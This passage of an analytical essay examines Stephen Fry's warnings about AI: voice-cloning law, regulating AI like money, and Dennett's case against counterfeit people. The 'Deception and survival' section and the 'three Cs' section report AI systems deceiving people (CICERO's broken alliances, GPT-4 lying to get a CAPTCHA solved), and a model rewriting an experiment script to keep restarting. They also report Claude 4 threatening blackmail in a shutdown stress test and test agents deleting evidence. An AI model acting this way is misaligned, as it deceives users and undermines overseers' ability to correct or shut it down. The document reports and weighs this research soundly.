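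In some states, American law applies to some of those strangers. In 1988 a federal appeals court, applying California law, let Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 that explicitly protects people's voices against AI imitation, and California restricted contracts that give away the right to make a replica. Senators introduced a national version, the NO FAKES Act, in 2024 and again in 2025. In July 2026 Caulfield's petition to the British Parliament, *Strengthen copyright laws on our voices*, could still cite only "state-level laws in the USA".

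People in Britain have no general right to their own voice or face. On 30 November 2026, Fry and other actors asked the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to create one, in an open letter organised by the performers' union Equity. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 Equity members signed it, while Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, gives a total of more than 6,000.

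The letter claims that "there are no protections in place", which is too strong. Equity's petition *Protect Performers*, on Megaphone UK, complains instead that nobody properly enforces copyright and data protection law. At CogX, Fry had said that his clone could read a call to storm parliament, pornography or a product endorsement. English courts already give celebrities a remedy for false endorsements. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won a case in 2002 over a doctored photograph that made him seem to endorse a radio station. Sharing a sexual deepfake image or video without consent has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024.

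Existing law is harder to apply to a sober documentary narration. Copyright protects a recording, but the owner is often the publisher, not the narrator. Copyright doesn't protect the sound of a voice, so a new sentence in Fry's voice may copy nothing that he owns. In *Beyond Copyright*, Bosher similarly argues to musicians that copyright may not be enough.

Save Our Voices Now, the group behind the three-second figure, wants everyone to own their voice as intellectual property and wants AI developers to have to prove they had consent. The second demand would help a performer who knows which developer to sue. But three years on, nobody has publicly named the person who made the clip of Fry's voice, and a new right over his voice would be of little use to him until someone does.

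## The King's lecture: greed, misuse and regulating AI like money

A year after the CogX speech, Fry told his audience at King's College London that people were a greater danger than the machines they built. He cited social media as part of his evidence. He had expected Twitter and Facebook to bring universal brotherhood, and King's quoted him calling himself "the chump who thought social media could save the world".

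Fry had made much the same confession at Hay and at CogX, but this time he gave a cause. In a column for the New Zealand news site Scoop, Martin LeFevre quotes him as saying that the platforms' algorithms were designed to "maximize engagement" and amplified "anger, outrage, resentment, envy, fear and hatred". That explanation makes social media a better guide to AI than it was at CogX, where it showed only that Fry had guessed wrong. A company that sells attention can profit from harming its users without intending to. From 2017 Facebook's ranking system gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, and the company's own researchers later found that posts that drew angry faces were more likely to contain misinformation.

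Fry also compared the AI companies to the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. Crude oil is made of "microscopic bits of ancient life", and AI's raw material is made of tiny pieces of human writing, playing and talking that billions of people have "dropped into the sediment", as PRINT quotes him. The comparison works for the scale of the material and for who gets rich from it. But unlike the organisms that became oil, many of the people whose work went into AI are alive and object to its use, including Fry, whose audiobooks someone had used to copy his voice.

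### Empathy and its imitation

Fry thought empathy was the quality machines were least likely ever to match. He said at King's College London that an AI system may know every recorded fact about the First World War, but that he knew more about it because he had read Wilfred Owen's poems and *All Quiet on the Western Front* and seen Stanley Kubrick's film *Paths of Glory*. Through them he could "smell, touch, hear, feel the war".

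The example is weaker than it sounds, because Fry wasn't in the trenches either. He learned about them from texts and a film, which a machine can process too. He can connect these with a lifetime of his own feelings. That may be a real difference, but nobody else can observe it directly.

Fry said that psychopaths can feign empathy, as does anyone who smiles and nods at a bore, and that machines would do it convincingly "very soon". He also asked whether human speech was any worthier than the "Bayesian parroting" of a language model. Children learn the difference between "saunter" and "swagger" from context, as a model does, without being taught it. A year earlier, at CogX, Fry had used "parrots" to belittle chatbots, but in the lecture he wondered whether the word applied to people too.

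Fry went a little too far there. He cited the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argues that children must be born with some grammatical structure because they hear too little speech to learn grammar from it alone. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Children and models both learn from context, but probably not in the same way.

His fear of feigned empathy has some experimental support. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found that AI could be better than people at making a partner feel close, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. This suggests that a label can change how people respond, which matters for the kind of law Fry wanted.

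### Deception and survival

Fry thought that something like natural selection was already acting on machines, and that a system determined to survive would treat anything in its way as "a threat or obstacle to be dealt with". He said AI systems had already lied, cheated, flattered and concealed. *Stephen Fry on AI's Ability to Manipulate and Mislead (Pshaw)* (RethinkingLife, 2025), a thread on the parenting forum Mumsnet, reproduces the passage, including his quotation from the journal *Patterns*.

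Fry quotes the *Patterns* article, *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), as saying that language models learned to deceive "from their self-training", but the article says "from their training". The added "self-" suggests that the machines taught themselves to lie, although developers had chosen the data and the goals.

The article surveys other people's experiments. It defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which doesn't require a machine to have beliefs or wishes. Park and colleagues listed more than a dozen systems in their 2023 version. The best known is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, and trained to be "largely honest". Playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend the same waters, and then told Germany it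 was ready to attack. In another case, GPT-4 got a person to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight.

These cases support Fry's claim that AI deceives people, but they don't show it doing so to survive. CICERO's false promises helped it win a game, GPT-4's deception helped it finish a task, and chatbots that flatter users do so because training rewarded answers that people liked. The closest case involved simulated organisms that escaped a cull of fast breeders by reproducing slowly only while a researcher tested them. Park and colleagues treated self-preservation in advanced AI mainly as a future risk.

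Fry's claim that AI systems had rewritten and relaunched "their own code" may refer to an incident the Japanese company Sakana AI described a month before the lecture. Its research system edited an experiment's script so that the script kept restarting itself, but did not alter the underlying model.

Better evidence for the survival claim came the next year, when Fortune (2025) reported that in a stress test, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair after it was threatened with being unplugged. The engineer was fictional and the testers had designed the situation to leave the model few other options, so the test shows what a model can do under pressure but doesn't measure how often one would do so.

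### The three Cs

Fry said machines can go wrong by themselves through bias, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), drift (getting worse as conditions change) and overfitting (learning examples too closely to cope with new ones). But he thought their misuse by "the three Cs", countries, corporations and criminals, was more urgent. He said greed united all three, using the word five times in under twenty words in the passage that TidBITS quotes.

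Greed describes the motives of corporations and criminals better than those of countries. Fry mentioned countries' "paranoias", and fear drove the arms race with China that he described at CogX. A large enough fine can deter a greedy company, but a frightened government needs some way to check what its rival is doing.

The three Cs also leave out people who mean well but make mistakes. One TidBITS reader imagined putting AI in charge of New York's traffic and forgetting to add "without killing pedestrians". Machines also now do more harm without being asked to. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and deleted the evidence. Fry's ranking was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to defend now.

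### AI as money

Roar News reported that Fry wanted AI regulated as strictly and as "multilaterally" as money because he thought the two ideas were similarly disruptive. TidBITS credits the comparison to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett's published argument is narrower and compares AI that passes as human to forged money. Weldon, in *Reflections*, his response to the lecture, also recalls Fry citing Dennett on counterfeiting.

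Strict regulation of money is really several controls, and each has a rough equivalent in AI:

| Control on money | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Banks need a licence, and supervisors inspect them | Licences and inspections for companies that train the most powerful models |
| Banks must identify customers and report suspicious payments | Cloud companies check who rents large amounts of computing power |
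| Forging banknotes is a serious crime | A ban on AI that passes as human |
| Countries punish the forgery of each other's notes | Countries enforce each other's bans |

Money is a better model than motoring in that it crosses borders as easily as software does. Governments can still control it, since a foreign bank that loses access to dollars can hardly trade. The equivalent for AI would be access to advanced chips, which few companies make. But once a developer has published a model for download, anyone with adequate hardware can run it, and no regulator can cut them off. Adam Engst, who recommended the lecture in TidBITS, said he would think about the idea in light of cryptocurrency, which people can use to move money without banks.

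The international part has a precedent too. In 1929 governments agreed in Geneva to punish forgery of foreign currency as severely as forgery of their own. They acted after police caught a ring that included senior officials forging French francs in Hungary. The convention hindered criminals, Fry's third C, but was less effective against countries, his first. It didn't stop Nazi Germany from forging British banknotes in the Second World War.

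### Counterfeit people

Dennett (2023), in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, began from the point that people have always treated forging money as a very serious crime. His essay packs many claims into a short space. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, reconstructs it on his blog in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, roughly as follows:

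1. Society should outlaw anything that risks destroying democracy or freedom, and severely punish those who create the risk.
2. Counterfeit people risk destroying both.
3. So society should outlaw counterfeit people and severely punish those who make them.

Dennett supported the second premise by arguing that people instinctively trust anything that behaves like a person, so whoever controls the fake people can exploit that trust. People who realise this may stop trusting strangers, or give up trying to tell who is real, and then they can't give the informed consent that democracy needs.

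The first premise is too broad, because partisan newspapers may also endanger democracy and few people want to imprison their owners. Dennett needs to add that counterfeit people do little good that AI openly identified as AI couldn't do. That is plausible, since a chatbot identified as a chatbot can still teach French.

In his main criticism, Danaher suggests that educated people may fear AI because it threatens their privileges, and cites three studies in which less skilled workers gained the most from using it. He adds that rulers often punished counterfeiters to protect their own power, and debased the coinage themselves when it suited them.

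This is interesting as history, but it is a weak objection because a person can have selfish reasons for saying something true. Danaher also accepts that Dennett's other fears still stand. The gains at work don't depend on deception, because a clerk can use a writing assistant without mistaking it for a colleague.

Danaher argues more convincingly near the end that the threat to freedom doesn't come mainly from AI's resemblance to people. Fry's own example of Facebook's ranking algorithm supports him. Nobody mistook the algorithm for a human being, so a ban on counterfeit people would not have applied to it.

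### Making AI identify itself

Dennett wanted AI developers to imitate the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that makes many photocopiers refuse to copy them. Developers would put a hidden mark in AI output, and phones, computers and televisions would detect it and warn the user. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he also wanted "horrific penalties" for removing the marks, and wanted companies to be liable for any misuse of their products.

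Dennett's system would mark the fakes, so a forger could evade it simply by leaving the mark off. That doesn't work with money because central banks mark the genuine notes, and a missing mark exposes a forgery. Park and colleagues also proposed marking fakes, along with a rule that chatbots introduce themselves as AI. They suggested digital signatures as well, to prove that a picture or text came from a particular person, which is closer to how banknotes work.

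The European Union now has a milder version of Dennett's law. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has required developers to ensure that chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Developers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-made text, sound and images, although lawmakers gave them a few extra months for products already on sale. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter rules for art and satire. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

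So the Act allows counterfeit people as long as they are labelled, and it doesn't require phone makers to look for the marks, a step Dennett thought essential. It also covers Fry's three Cs unevenly. Corporations have to comply, but military and national security uses are exempt, and criminals will ignore it.

Marcus Weldon, who had joined Fry on stage, proposed five rules of "transparency" afterwards:

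- An AI system must identify itself as AI when a person asks.
- It must reveal its goals, the origins of its training data and how accurately it answers standard tests.
- If it recommends content or takes part in a community, it must reveal its presence and the principle it follows.
- It must guarantee not to use people's data to harm them.
- It must explain its reasoning in words that people can understand.

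The first rule is weaker than the EU's because it helps only people who already suspect something. The fourth is a promise of good conduct and has little to do with transparency. The fifth is the hardest to meet, and Weldon himself expects AI's reasoning to be "impenetrable". A fluent explanation may also be false. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model chose suspects based on their race and then justified each choice with other evidence.

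### The river and the bomb

Fry compared regulation to managing a river, which, in the PRINT columnist's summary, people must channel, dredge, dam and oversee. The columnist adds that engineers who redirect real rivers often cause new problems. The image suits regulation better than the tsunami Fry had used at CogX. Roar News reported that he now preferred a "creeping tide" to a tsunami, although a summary of the published text still has him using "tsunami". The passage on empathy, where the waters "lap around our ankles", fits the image of a tide.

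He ended with an appeal from the manifesto that Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued against nuclear war in 1955, "remember your humanity and forget the rest". To make leaders listen, he wanted pressure from academics, judges, unions, students and pensioners. The appeal is in some tension with his diagnosis, since people ruled by greed seem unlikely to respond to it. Laws against forgery, by contrast, don't depend on the conscience of forgers. The manifesto also called for a conference of scientists, and from 1957 the Pugwash meetings brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War.

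A commenter in the TidBITS discussion, probably Engst, doubted the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. The commenter argued that everyone understands what a bomb does, individuals can't use one for their own benefit, and corporations lead the development of AI but don't own bombs. Another reader replied that people once expected nuclear explosives to help with mining and spacecraft. Dennett had thought AI harder to control than bombs because it can reproduce and they can't.

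### The reception

The best-known line from the evening was about Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. "They are the worst polluters in human history," Fry said, according to the press release that King's College London (2024) issued on 13 September. The university's current web page keeps most of that release but omits this line. GMX's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk branded 'worst polluters in human history'* made it the headline and wrongly reported that Fry had attacked the "environmental impacts" of the two men's platforms. The same article quotes him accusing their companies of filling "the waters of our culture" with filth.

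Coverage of the lecture, like coverage of the CogX speech, gave less attention to Fry's proposed remedy than to striking details. Roar News and TidBITS mention his proposal to regulate AI like money, but GMX doesn't.

Some readers saw no reason to listen to Fry. One asked on Mumsnet why anyone should trust him on AI, though part of the hostility in that thread came from a separate dispute over women's rights. Fry had already conceded that he was a poor forecaster, and in the lecture he called people in general "decidedly hopeless" at knowing where technology will take them. His lack of technical training shows in the passage on survival, where his evidence didn't quite fit, but nobody needs that training to notice that companies chase profit. An aerospace engineer in the TidBITS discussion made a similar point, saying that Fry was talking about "the human side" and that this was the harder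 problem.

Fry brought up water again in January 2025 at Bett, an education technology show in London. The Independent's *Sir Stephen Fry says AI is 'not immune from contamination'* reports that he compared AI itself to water that might come to carry "raw sewage and chemicals", because it is "entirely composed of everything out there". The comparison overlooks the fact that developers filter their data before training. Fry named the three Cs again and said that AI should "declare itself", much as Dennett had wanted. He also worried that it could do "too much" for people. At King's he had suggested that people might find new ways to exercise their brains, just as they started going to gyms when they stopped working in the fields. At Bett he gave the example of an AI tutor that questions a child as Socrates questioned his pupils.
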